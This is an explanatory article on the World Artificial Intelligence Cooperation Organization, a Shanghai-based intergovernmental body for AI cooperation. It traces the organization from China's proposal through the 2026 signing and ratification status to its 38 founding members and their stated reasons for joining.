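# The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

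## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and where did it come from?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organization for cooperation on AI, with headquarters in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. In August, SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, reported in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called China the organization's initiator and host and said it would focus on cooperation with countries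 of the Global South.

### The basic terms

An intergovernmental organization is a body that states create by treaty and join as members. A government first signs the treaty to formally endorse its text, but where ratification is required, signing usually does not yet bind the state. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, often after its legislature approves. The treaty enters into force, meaning it takes legal effect, usually once a set number of states have ratified it.

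More than a year can pass between a treaty's adoption and its entry into force. Governments adopted the founding treaty of the Organisation of Southern Cooperation (OSC), the *Constitutive Charter* (2020), on 29 January 2020. It entered into force on 18 May 2021, after ten of the founding signatories had submitted acceptances, which are equivalent to ratifications. Chinese officials call every country that has signed the WAICO agreement a "founding member", whether or not it has ratified, so the figure of 38 counts signatories and doesn't show how many states are legally bound.

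"Global South" is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. China counts itself among them. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, uses the term broadly enough to cover all 29 original signatories, including Russia. China mainly offers these countries capacity-building, which means help acquiring the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and develop AI.

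The organization is easy to confuse with the World AI Conference (WAIC), the yearly event in Shanghai where China proposed and announced it. Several national ministries and the Shanghai government founded the conference in 2018 to connect AI companies, researchers and developers, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. Since 2024 it has run alongside a diplomatic meeting on AI governance. Attending the conference does not commit a government to anything. In July 2026, official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), but only 29 countries signed the agreement. Thailand's prime minister attended, for example, but Thailand was not among the 37 members SESEC listed the following month.

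### From a declaration to a proposal, 2023–2025

China's leaders trace WAICO to October 2023, when President Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, an eleven-point declaration that China (2025) later submitted in full to a United Nations panel on science and technology for development. Under the declaration, all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. China also opposed "exclusive groups" and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI. The declaration named no country, but the United States had begun to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier.

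In the Initiative, China also called for a testing system based on risk levels, AI that always stays under human control, and a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military uses, especially from the major powers. These commitments are broad, and the Initiative includes no procedure for carrying them out.

The idea for WAICO comes from the eleventh point, where China asked for a stronger voice for developing countries and backed "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution" to govern AI. The proposal was new, but China left open what kind of institution it would be, who would belong to it and what powers it would have. China seemed to settle only that the institution would be inside the United Nations, and it later changed its position on that.

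Through 2024, China kept to declarations and UN resolutions. In July, the Shanghai conference issued a declaration supporting a global AI governance mechanism, with the UN as the main channel. The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building by consensus, and in September China followed it with its own action plan on the subject. None of these steps created an organization or proposed one by name.

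Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the opening of that year's conference. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Li described AI governance as fragmented and argued that countries needed to coordinate more closely to arrive at a framework and rules with broad support. Li also named machine hallucinations, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI as risks. On the same day, the conference released a separate document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan.

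That afternoon, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu set out three goals for the new body in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025). WAICO should be a platform that connects supply with demand, so that AI technology and other factors of production can move more freely across borders. It should help developing countries build capacity. It should also bring countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards closer together, so as to "gradually form" a widely agreed global framework with standards and norms. The third goal is the most ambitious, because states would use WAICO to write rules as well as to exchange training and technology.

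Ma left nearly everything else open, saying that China was "currently considering" Shanghai for the headquarters and would discuss the arrangements with countries interested in joining. *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua citing unnamed people involved in the matter, also described the choice of Shanghai as tentative and the terms as subject to talks with willing countries. Nobody had yet said publicly who would pay, how members would vote or what the organization could require of them.

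Ma said the UN would remain the main channel of AI governance and WAICO would complement its work. This is a shift from the 2023 Initiative, in which China spoke of creating an institution through discussions within the UN framework. Ma was instead inviting governments to join a Chinese preparatory process for a body that would operate alongside the UN.

### The year of preparation

Xi presented the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), this was the first time China's top leader had formally presented it at a multilateral summit. APEC's members include the United States, Japan and Australia, so the audience was much broader than the group of countries that eventually signed. Xi hoped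 that WAICO would supply "public goods on AI" through cooperation on strategies, rules and standards. His involvement gave the project more political weight but didn't develop its design. Fudan's account mentions a "positive response" from the international community but no commitments from governments.

The next public step came on 17 June 2026, when China's State Council Information Office held a press conference on a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said there that China was accelerating its preparations for WAICO and welcomed all parties (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). The faster pace was new. The state broadcaster CGTN still called Shanghai the "tentatively planned" headquarters that day, and Fudan wrote only that preparations would "continue to move forward" at the July conference. Neither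 mentioned a signing, which took place 29 days later.

Outsiders at that point had very little to examine. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored the institutional structure of fifteen AI governance bodies and texts in a June 2026 draft paper, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, with a point for each of five features: a clear membership, a published charter, rules on how members vote, a budget and a secretariat. WAICO scored one out of five, level with the 2023 Initiative, which is only a declaration, and three points behind the Global Partnership on AI, a group launched in 2020, mostly by advanced economies. The score rests on public documents, however, and governments may well have had a draft treaty by then.

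There is some evidence that they did. Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development posted a draft agreement on the country's portal for proposed legal acts and took public comments until 15 July, the day before the ceremony. In *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*, Elgeldina reported for the Kazakh outlet Orda.kz that under the draft, members would work together on governance, standardization and safe development of AI, for civilian purposes only. Elgeldina also wrote that the ministry prepared the draft, probably meaning the national paperwork for Kazakhstan's signature. A consultation ending so late could hardly have changed a treaty that 28 other governments were about to sign.

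It is not publicly known who wrote the treaty or in what order China approached other governments. András Hárs, an international lawyer at Hungary's University of Public Service, wrote two days after the signing, in Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026), that the text was not yet available to the public and had "naturally" circulated among the states invited in the first round. The word "naturally" suggests that he was inferring this from how treaties usually come about. The inference is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the invited states could change the text. Guey and colleagues knew of reports about the regional spread of the invited countries, but found no official list.

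The AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) links a speeding-up of the plan to joint work by China and Zambia on capacity-building at UN headquarters in New York. Zambia later signed, but the summary gives no dates and doesn't explain how the joint work would have sped up the plan. An AI-generated summary is also weak evidence for a claim about diplomacy.

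The wording of the treaty is better evidence of Chinese influence. At Gyeongju, Xi called for the "sound and orderly development" of AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", with the well-being of all humanity in mind. Under the founding agreement, as summarized by the foreign ministry, the organization's aim is the "healthy, orderly development" of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", for the benefit of all humanity. The agreement also uses the phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", which China had used in the 2023 Initiative and Ma had repeated in 2025. The statement of purpose is therefore close to a Chinese text, but governments fight over such clauses less than any other part of a treaty, so the resemblance is weak evidence of who shaped the rules on voting or money.

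Public statements are the only available evidence of what changed over the year. Shanghai went from a possibility to a settled choice. Military AI, which had a sentence in the 2023 Initiative, was dropped, if the Kazakh draft matches the final text on this point. The order of priorities also looks different. Ma began with connecting supply and demand and ended with a global framework of rules, while SESEC's list of August 2026 begins with capacity-building and ends with support for the UN. This is too little evidence to infer a concession to developing countries or a retreat from rule-making, since standardization was still in the Kazakh draft and summaries by two different writers can differ even if no bargaining took place.

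### The signing and the announcement

Representatives of the 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, on the eve of the conference. Wang Yi signed for China. The other signatories named in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) were the deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan; Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs; and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the Russian president's office. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

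The signing gave WAICO its first treaty text, fixed seat, list of members and legal description, as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. "Independent" means that WAICO stands outside the UN system, which had been an open question since 2023. It was still undecided when the treaty would become binding, who would run the organization and where it would work besides Shanghai. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was already offering to host a regional office for Central Asia.

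Xi announced the organization the next day in the opening speech of the conference, calling it a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development". His main addition was a promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also quoted Guterres calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. The "first" in Xinhua's headline holds only for a standing organization with its own founding treaty and devoted entirely to AI, because governments had already been cooperating in the Global Partnership on AI for six years.

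On 31 July, representatives of five more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed in the presence of Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

### China's stated reasons for a new body

Li argued in 2025 that AI governance is fragmented and needs coordination. The premise is sound enough, since Guey and colleagues cite an inventory of more than a hundred institutions in the field. A new organization adds to that number, and it could reduce the fragmentation only if the governments that lead the existing bodies joined it or agreed to work with it. But the United States, Japan, South Korea and every member of the European Union stayed away from the signing.

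Chinese officials have emphasized the gap between rich and poor countries far more. Ma, Wang and Xi all presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's wish to close the "AI divide" and share in the gains. Guey and colleagues rated how much emphasis each body or text puts on closing the global gap, from 0 to 2. Of the eight Western or Western-led bodies and texts in their sample, six scored 0 and two scored 1, which gives China some support. A developing country will not find much help with computing power or training from those bodies. However, the UN's new AI mechanisms and the recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, are open to every state, and both scored 2. The divide is therefore a good reason for an organization that puts development first, but a weaker reason for building one outside the UN.

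China also had a commercial reason, which Ma was fairly open about. He said China was ready to share the "vast opportunities" of its own modernization, and a platform that connects supply with demand suits a country with so much to sell. Xinhua put China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, with over 6,200 companies. Ma justified the choice of Shanghai by citing the "first mover advantage" that China and the city have in AI. China's commercial interests need not conflict with those of the members, many of whom want cheap and capable models and do not much mind where they come from.

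Ma's last reason was geopolitical. Ma opened the speech by complaining that "unilateralism, hegemonism and protectionism" were damaging the UN-centred international order, and presented WAICO as a way to practise multilateralism.

Hárs offers an explanation for why China moved from an institution within the UN framework to one of its own. According to Hárs, China works inside an existing organization if it can gain enough influence there, as in the World Health Organization, because an old institution brings prestige that a new one lacks. If Western powers hold on to the leading positions, as in the International Monetary Fund, China builds a parallel institution such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. AI fits neither case exactly, since there was no established world body to join or copy. Hárs guesses that governments' views on AI were so far apart that a universal organization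 at UN level was unlikely any time soon, and that China could shape an organization under its own leadership to suit its interests. Hárs considers several states' reluctance to engage with such a body a major disadvantage. The explanation fits the sequence of events from 2023 to 2026, though no Chinese official has given it as the reason.

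## What does the founding agreement say, and is it in force?

As of early December 2026, WAICO probably did not yet exist as a legal body. China and Russia had approved the founding agreement domestically, but no government had announced that it was in force, and the number of ratifications it needs is not public. The final text does not seem to be public either, so its provisions are known from summaries by governments and state media. These summaries cover the aims and some of the functions but leave out voting, finances and most other details of how the organization works.

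The agreement's text should eventually be published. Under Chinese law, treaties approved by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full congress's yearly sessions, appear in the committee's gazette. The closest public text so far is a draft that Kazakhstan's AI ministry posted online for comment before the signing, which may differ from the signed version.

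### Aims and functions

The Chinese summaries add little to the general aim of promoting global governance and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also lists a "people-centered principle" but does not explain what it would require. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) attributes the same principles directly to the agreement.

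On the day of the signing, the office of Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko gave a more practical account, which the business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) summarized in *Россия вошла в число учредителей Всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026). According to this account, WAICO aims to expand cooperation on AI in line with the principles of the UN Charter, make AI technologies and services more accessible, and promote AI products that are safe, ethical and trustworthy.

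The two governments' accounts are compatible, but only the Chinese one mentions "global governance" and only the Russian one mentions wider access to technology. This may be because Chinese officials were paraphrasing a general clause about the organization's purpose, while Russian officials were paraphrasing a later list of objectives. Both accounts mention safety, but neither explains what counts as safe or who would judge it.

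Only the Russian summary, from Grigorenko's office, describes the organization's functions. It lists three: raising the consistency of technical standards, promoting interoperability, and encouraging efforts to build an open-source ecosystem. It introduces them with "including", so the full list is longer. SESEC's August list, for example, started with capacity-building, which the Russian summary does not mention.

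A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as a common way to measure how often a model makes mistakes. If two countries use different tests, a company that sells in both has to test its product twice. More consistent standards would let it avoid the second test. Interoperability means that products from different suppliers work together, as when software written for one company's AI chips also runs on another's. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may use and change. A government that builds on it depends less on a single supplier, though it still needs computing power and people who can maintain the system.

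Summaries of the agreement use different verbs for these functions, and the choice of verb affects how strong the functions are. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists "harmonizing" standards, "ensuring" interoperability and "supporting" open source. An organization would need some power over what companies build to ensure interoperability, but it could promote interoperability with just a conference and a set of guidelines. The Russian wording is the better guide because it came from a signatory's government, and the RCC's notice, published the following day, reads like a shortened version of it.

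Non-binding work on standards can have legal effects later. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade generally requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where those exist. If WAICO wrote its own standards and other countries accepted them as international, those standards could influence trade disputes. Both would be large steps, and the summaries give WAICO a role only in making standards more consistent, not in writing them.

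### The provisions that are missing

For most of the remaining provisions there is either no public information or only indirect evidence.

| Provision | What is public | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and principles | Cooperation and global governance; wider access; safe and ethical AI | Chinese and Russian summaries |
| Functions | More consistent standards, interoperability, open source; the list is incomplete | Russian summary |
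| Seat | Shanghai | Chinese summaries |
| Organs, head and voting | Nothing | None |
| Money | Nothing | None |
| Admission | Signing continued until at least 31 July 2026; conditions unknown | Reports of later signings |
| Withdrawal | Nothing | None |
| Privileges in China | Nothing | None |
| Settlement of disputes | Nothing direct | Inference from China's approval |
| Entry into force | States approve the agreement after signing it; the number needed is unknown | Chinese and Russian approvals |

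An intergovernmental organization usually has an assembly of all members, a secretariat under a secretary-general or director-general, and often a smaller council that meets more frequently than the assembly. WAICO has not made public whether it follows this pattern. SESEC reported in August that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. This could mean that the agreement sets up the organs and leaves only the posts to fill, or that it leaves the rules themselves to the first meeting of the members. The second would matter much more, because governments would have signed before knowing the voting rules.

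The same goes for funding. Some organizations charge compulsory dues on a fixed scale, others rely on voluntary contributions, and a host country often pays for the building and the first years of operation. Compulsory dues would also slow ratification in some countries. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Brazil as a founding member, and Brazil's constitution requires Congress to approve treaties that impose costs on the nation, which often takes years.

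Slightly more is known about admission. According to *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a notice from China's state broadcaster on the business news site 每经网, Dominica signed on 30 July, and Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, the same day as the five countries that met Liu Bin. These eight signatures in two days brought the total to 37. The eight countries also count as founding members, so attending the July ceremony brought no visible advantage.

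The rush at the end of July may mean that there was a deadline for founding members. If there was, it is unclear how the 38th country joined, since SESEC still counted 37 in August. Once a treaty closes for signature, a new country normally accedes to it, a single step that replaces signing and ratifying. China says it welcomes more members, so there must be a way to join or plans for one. It has not said whether existing members would vote on applicants.

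Nothing has been published about whether or how members can withdraw. Most founding treaties let a member leave after giving notice, often of a year. If a treaty has no such clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the main rules on how treaties work, lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

Host states commonly promise an international organization that police will not enter its premises without permission, that its archives are off limits, and that its staff cannot be sued over their official work. For an AI organization, the archives could include members' datasets, records of security flaws or the results of tests on national systems. Whether Chinese authorities could demand such material from an office in Shanghai would depend on the wording of the promise. The details usually go into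 a separate headquarters agreement between the organization and its host, which WAICO can't conclude until WAICO itself exists. Chinese officials have not mentioned such an agreement.

The agreement probably does not give the International Court of Justice compulsory jurisdiction over disputes. China habitually refuses to let the court rule on disputes over the treaties it joins. When a treaty has a clause allowing this, the Standing Committee normally attaches a reservation, a statement that China does not accept the clause. The committee's decision approving the WAICO agreement, reproduced in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence with no reservation. Members will most likely settle disputes by negotiation, as in many treaties of this kind, but this is a guess.

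### What would bind the members

The summaries describe WAICO's role only as encouragement, using the verbs "expand", "promote", "raise" and "encourage". They mention no duty for members to pass an AI law, test a model before release, adopt a standard or share technology, so a member that did none of these would break no publicly known rule.

Russia's way of joining is the best available evidence that WAICO's organs will not be able to give orders to members. Russian law requires parliament to ratify a treaty on joining an international organization if the treaty hands over some of the state's powers or makes the organization's decisions legally binding on Russia. In November the Russian government accepted the WAICO agreement by its own decree, without a vote in parliament. Its lawyers presumably concluded that the agreement did neither. The evidence is still only an inference from one government's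 procedure.

China sent the agreement to its legislature, but this does not necessarily mean that the agreement imposes heavier obligations. Under Chinese law, the Standing Committee also decides on treaties whose parties have agreed that ratification is necessary, and on treaties whose terms differ from domestic law. Immunities for an organization in Shanghai could be enough to put the agreement in the second group.

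The agreement probably creates some binding duties, because even organizations that only advise their members usually have binding rules on dues, immunities and notice of withdrawal. They could not operate without them. These duties don't apply until the agreement is in force. Until then, a state that has signed subject to ratification has only the duty, under the Vienna Convention, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. WAICO's aims are so broad that it is hard to think of anything a government might plausibly do that would breach that duty.

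### Approval in China and Russia

The Standing Committee approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, at the close of its 25th session. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (新华网, 2026), 154 members attended, enough for a quorum. The report gives no vote count. On the same day, the committee also passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, revised the Water Law and dismissed the minister of industry and information technology.

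In their one-sentence decision, the legislators set no date for the agreement to take effect and attached no conditions.

Xinhua's English service reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) that lawmakers had voted to "ratify" the agreement, but the Chinese word, *pizhun*, can mean either approve or ratify. The vote was a domestic act. Under China's constitution, the president then ratifies the treaty on the basis of the committee's decision, and China is bound internationally only when it hands over a formal document or notifies the other parties. China may well have done this within days of the vote, but the reports of 6 November do not mention it.

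Russia followed twelve days later. Казаков (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported for the Russian state news site Vesti that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement, which the government published on 18 November. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, and states tend to use it when their parliament does not have to vote. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, uses *pizhun* ("approve" or "ratify") in the headline but the Chinese word for "accept" when quoting the decree.

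In the decree, Mishustin also instructed Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government that Russia had accepted the agreement. A state normally sends such a notice to the treaty's depositary, the government or organization that keeps the original, receives the ratifications and tells the other parties about them, so WAICO's depositary is almost certainly China. It is not unusual for a host country to take on this role, which comes with a duty to be impartial. But China will know the number of ratifications first, and outsiders may have to wait for China to publish it or work it out from national gazettes.

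Russia's paperwork shows signing and acceptance as separate steps four months apart. Парламентская газета's *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, covers the earlier order on signing. The digital ministry proposed that Russia sign, the foreign and justice ministries agreed, and the government told the digital ministry to sign on its behalf. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, signed, but China's foreign ministry named Maxim Oreshkin of the Kremlin staff among the signatories, probably because he was the most senior Russian in the room.

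No other signatory is widely known to have approved the agreement. Some could have done so with little publicity, since a small country can accept a treaty by cabinet decision and announce it only in an official journal.

### Does the organization legally exist?

An intergovernmental organization comes into legal existence when its founding treaty enters into force, unless the states agree to apply the treaty provisionally before then. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in the way and on the date it specifies. If it doesn't specify these and the states haven't agreed on them separately, every state that negotiated the treaty must consent first. Founding treaties nearly always require fewer states to consent, and the number required for WAICO is the most important missing fact about its legal status.

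Chinese officials' statements suggest that WAICO is still being set up. At a government briefing on 3 November, three days before the vote, Wang Ruomeng said that China was working to bring WAICO into actual operation and that it had 38 founding members, according to *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CRI. Wang is deputy head of the department for innovation and high technology at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

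On 9 November, three days after the vote, a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun for more details about the legislature's decision, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). Guo recalled that Xi had announced in July that WAICO had come into being and that 38 countries had become founding members. He said that China, "as the initiator and host country", had been the first to approve the agreement, which showed its sincerity and commitment to advancing the preparations. He added that China would keep working to turn WAICO into a functioning body and would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

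The journalist did not ask whether the agreement was in force, and Guo did not say. If China was the first signatory to complete its approval, no other had done so before 6 November, nearly four months after the signing. If preparations were still moving forward, the July announcement was a political step that did not legally establish WAICO. Guo also described the work ahead in the same way Wang had before the vote, so the approval does not seem to have changed WAICO's status.

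A 15 November commentary in the Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily, reprinted by 经济日报 as *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), says that by finishing its domestic procedure first, China had "created conditions" for WAICO to operate and set an example for the other founding members. This wording also suggests that WAICO did not yet have enough ratifications.

Three days later there were two known approvals. Two would be enough only if the agreement set an extremely low threshold, and China would have had strong reason to announce that it had entered into force. A few unreported approvals may already have met the requirement, with a waiting period now running. Even so, as of early December the agreement is most likely not in force.

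Until the agreement is in force, WAICO normally cannot own property, hire staff or sign contracts in its own name, and nobody owes it dues. Neither Wang nor Guo mentioned an interim secretariat, a building or a candidate to lead it. China can still start programmes under WAICO's name and pay for them itself, and countries can take part without ratifying the agreement.

The order in which states ratify may also matter. Only states bound by the treaty are full members when it enters into force, and the first meeting typically adopts the rules of procedure and the budget and chooses a head. Governments that can approve a treaty by decree will tend to join in time for these decisions, while those that need a vote in an independent-minded parliament may join too late.

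### A comparison with the International Organization for Mediation

China has recently taken another organization through the same steps. The International Organization for Mediation, based in Hong Kong, helps states and companies settle disputes through a neutral third party. It is the closest available model for WAICO's timetable because China initiated it, hosts it and drew most of its signatories from the Global South.

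| Step | International Organization for Mediation | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory office opens | February 2023 | None announced |
| Signing | 30 May 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| China's legislature approves | Late June 2025 | 6 November 2026 |
| Entry into force | 29 August 2025 | Not announced |
| Organization opens | 20 October 2025 | Not announced |

The mediation body's agreement entered into force 91 days after signing, and the body opened 143 days after signing, with former Hong Kong justice secretary Teresa Cheng as secretary-general. WAICO has no announced date for either step. The 143rd day after its signing is 6 December 2026.

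Most of the delay so far comes from China's procedure. The Standing Committee approved the mediation treaty about four weeks after it was signed, but took 113 days to approve the WAICO agreement. The committee usually meets about every two months, so it probably had an earlier chance to approve it. The Guangming Daily commentary praised China for responding with "the fastest action". China did act faster than the other signatories, but more slowly than it had on the mediation treaty the year before. No official has explained the difference. The agreement may have needed more work by more ministries, since AI affects industry, data, security and trade.

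If WAICO kept to the mediation body's pace from the date of China's approval, the agreement would enter into force in early January 2027 and the organization would open around the beginning of March. These dates are a rough guide to how fast the process can go when China wants it to, but a poor forecast, mainly because WAICO's agreement may need more ratifications than the three the mediation treaty required. If it also needs three, one more country after China and Russia would be enough. If it needs ten, as the Organisation of Southern Cooperation did, and the wait is as long as that organization's, almost sixteen months, it would last until November 2027.

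The mediation body also had a head start. Its preparatory office had worked in Hong Kong for more than two years before the signing, and it had a building and a narrow task that people were already trained to do. WAICO went from a public proposal to a signed treaty in less than a year, and its tasks range from technical standards to training. The treaty could enter into force quickly and still leave WAICO with little to do for some time, because ratification does not provide a budget, staff or a work programme.

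## Which countries have joined, which have not, and why?

The names of 37 of WAICO's 38 founding members are public. The table below follows the list SESEC published in August, except that SESEC counts Russia as Asian.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (15) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
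| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe (4) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The first news reports left out Nicaragua, one of the 29 countries that signed the agreement. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) listed only 28: Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026), an article in the financial magazine The Asset, includes Nicaragua among the first signatories but omits Pakistan.

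The 38th member is harder to identify. Two Chinese officials gave the figure of 38 in November, but neither said which country had joined last. According to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, the South China Morning Post had already counted 38 members about a month after the signing. SESEC counted 37 on 7 August, so the last country probably signed around the middle of that month. If so, WAICO gained nine members in about its first month and none between then and 9 November.

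Diplomats already in Beijing signed for most of the later signatories. Fudan University's notice lists ministers from Brunei and Togo, ambassadors from Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan and Tanzania, and Vietnam's chargé d'affaires, who stands in for an absent ambassador. An authorized diplomat's signature is as valid as a deputy prime minister's, so the signers' lower rank is only weak evidence of lower interest.

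Any state can join, according to SESEC, which describes the agreement in more detail than the Chinese and Russian governments' summaries do. SESEC also describes a Council that makes the organization's decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council may grant observer status to non-member states, so a government unwilling to join could still follow the organization's work.

### Size, wealth and AI capacity

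SESEC cites an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. The population share is lower, at about 40 percent, or 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, according to UN estimates for 2025. China has more than two fifths of the members' combined population, and the other 36 together have less than a quarter of the world's population.

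The organization's members produce roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, and China produces about two thirds of that quarter, according to the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025. The World Bank's July 2025 classification listed only three members, Russia, Oman and Brunei, as high-income, and placed Mozambique, Sudan and Togo in the lowest income group.

The gap is widest in AI itself. Starr cites the British company Tortoise Media's December 2025 Global AI Index, which ranks countries by innovation, implementation and investment. China came second, after the United States. Malaysia came 24th, Brazil 25th and Russia 29th, and no other WAICO member was in the top 30.

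China is the only member whose companies train models close to the best American ones. Russia has large language models of its own. Kazakhstan and Indonesia also have national language models, but their developers built the first ones on open-weight models from Meta and Google. Malaysia's strength is in hardware. Starr cites an IMF ranking that puts it fourth in the world in net exports of AI-related equipment, behind Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand.

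Many of the members already meet in other groups that include China. Nine of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security and economic group, have signed, all except India. Seven members of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, have also signed. Seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, have joined. China already had an audience in these groups, which may explain how it found 28 co-signatories within a year of proposing the organization.

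In July, András Hárs wrote in Ludovika that he was surprised only ten of the African Union's 55 members had signed, given China's supposed influence in Africa. Three more signed at the end of the month, but Nigeria and Egypt, two of the continent's largest economies, still have not.

### The reasons members gave

President Tokayev of Kazakhstan made the most ambitious case for joining. Xinhua reported that he praised China's leadership and told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of global AI. According to the AI-generated summary from Caixin Global, he also argued that AI governance must cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics, and that it offers a historic chance to move beyond zero-sum competition. He proposed a "digital bridge" with China under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure investment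 programme. This proposal and his offer to host a regional office suggest that Kazakhstan hopes to become the organization's hub in Central Asia.

Indonesia's government gave a more practical reason for joining. Angga Raka Prabowo, the deputy minister for communications and digital affairs, called WAICO "an integral part of global AI governance and equitable technology transfer", according to Starr. The government also said membership fits its four-year AI roadmap and the ethical guidelines it is finishing. Its official statement describes WAICO as an organization for civilian AI, according to the summary in MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026).

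Indonesia's coordinating minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for AI and semiconductors, and that the two initiatives had different orientations and priorities. Indonesia belongs to WAICO but not to Pax Silica, so the remark seems meant to reassure Washington, and perhaps to keep open the possibility of joining both.

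Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models, and that active membership would help it promote its products abroad. He also mentioned learning from other countries' best practices. Most members would instead be buying or borrowing the technology. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global's summary, and hoped that AI would help countries cooperate and not divide them.

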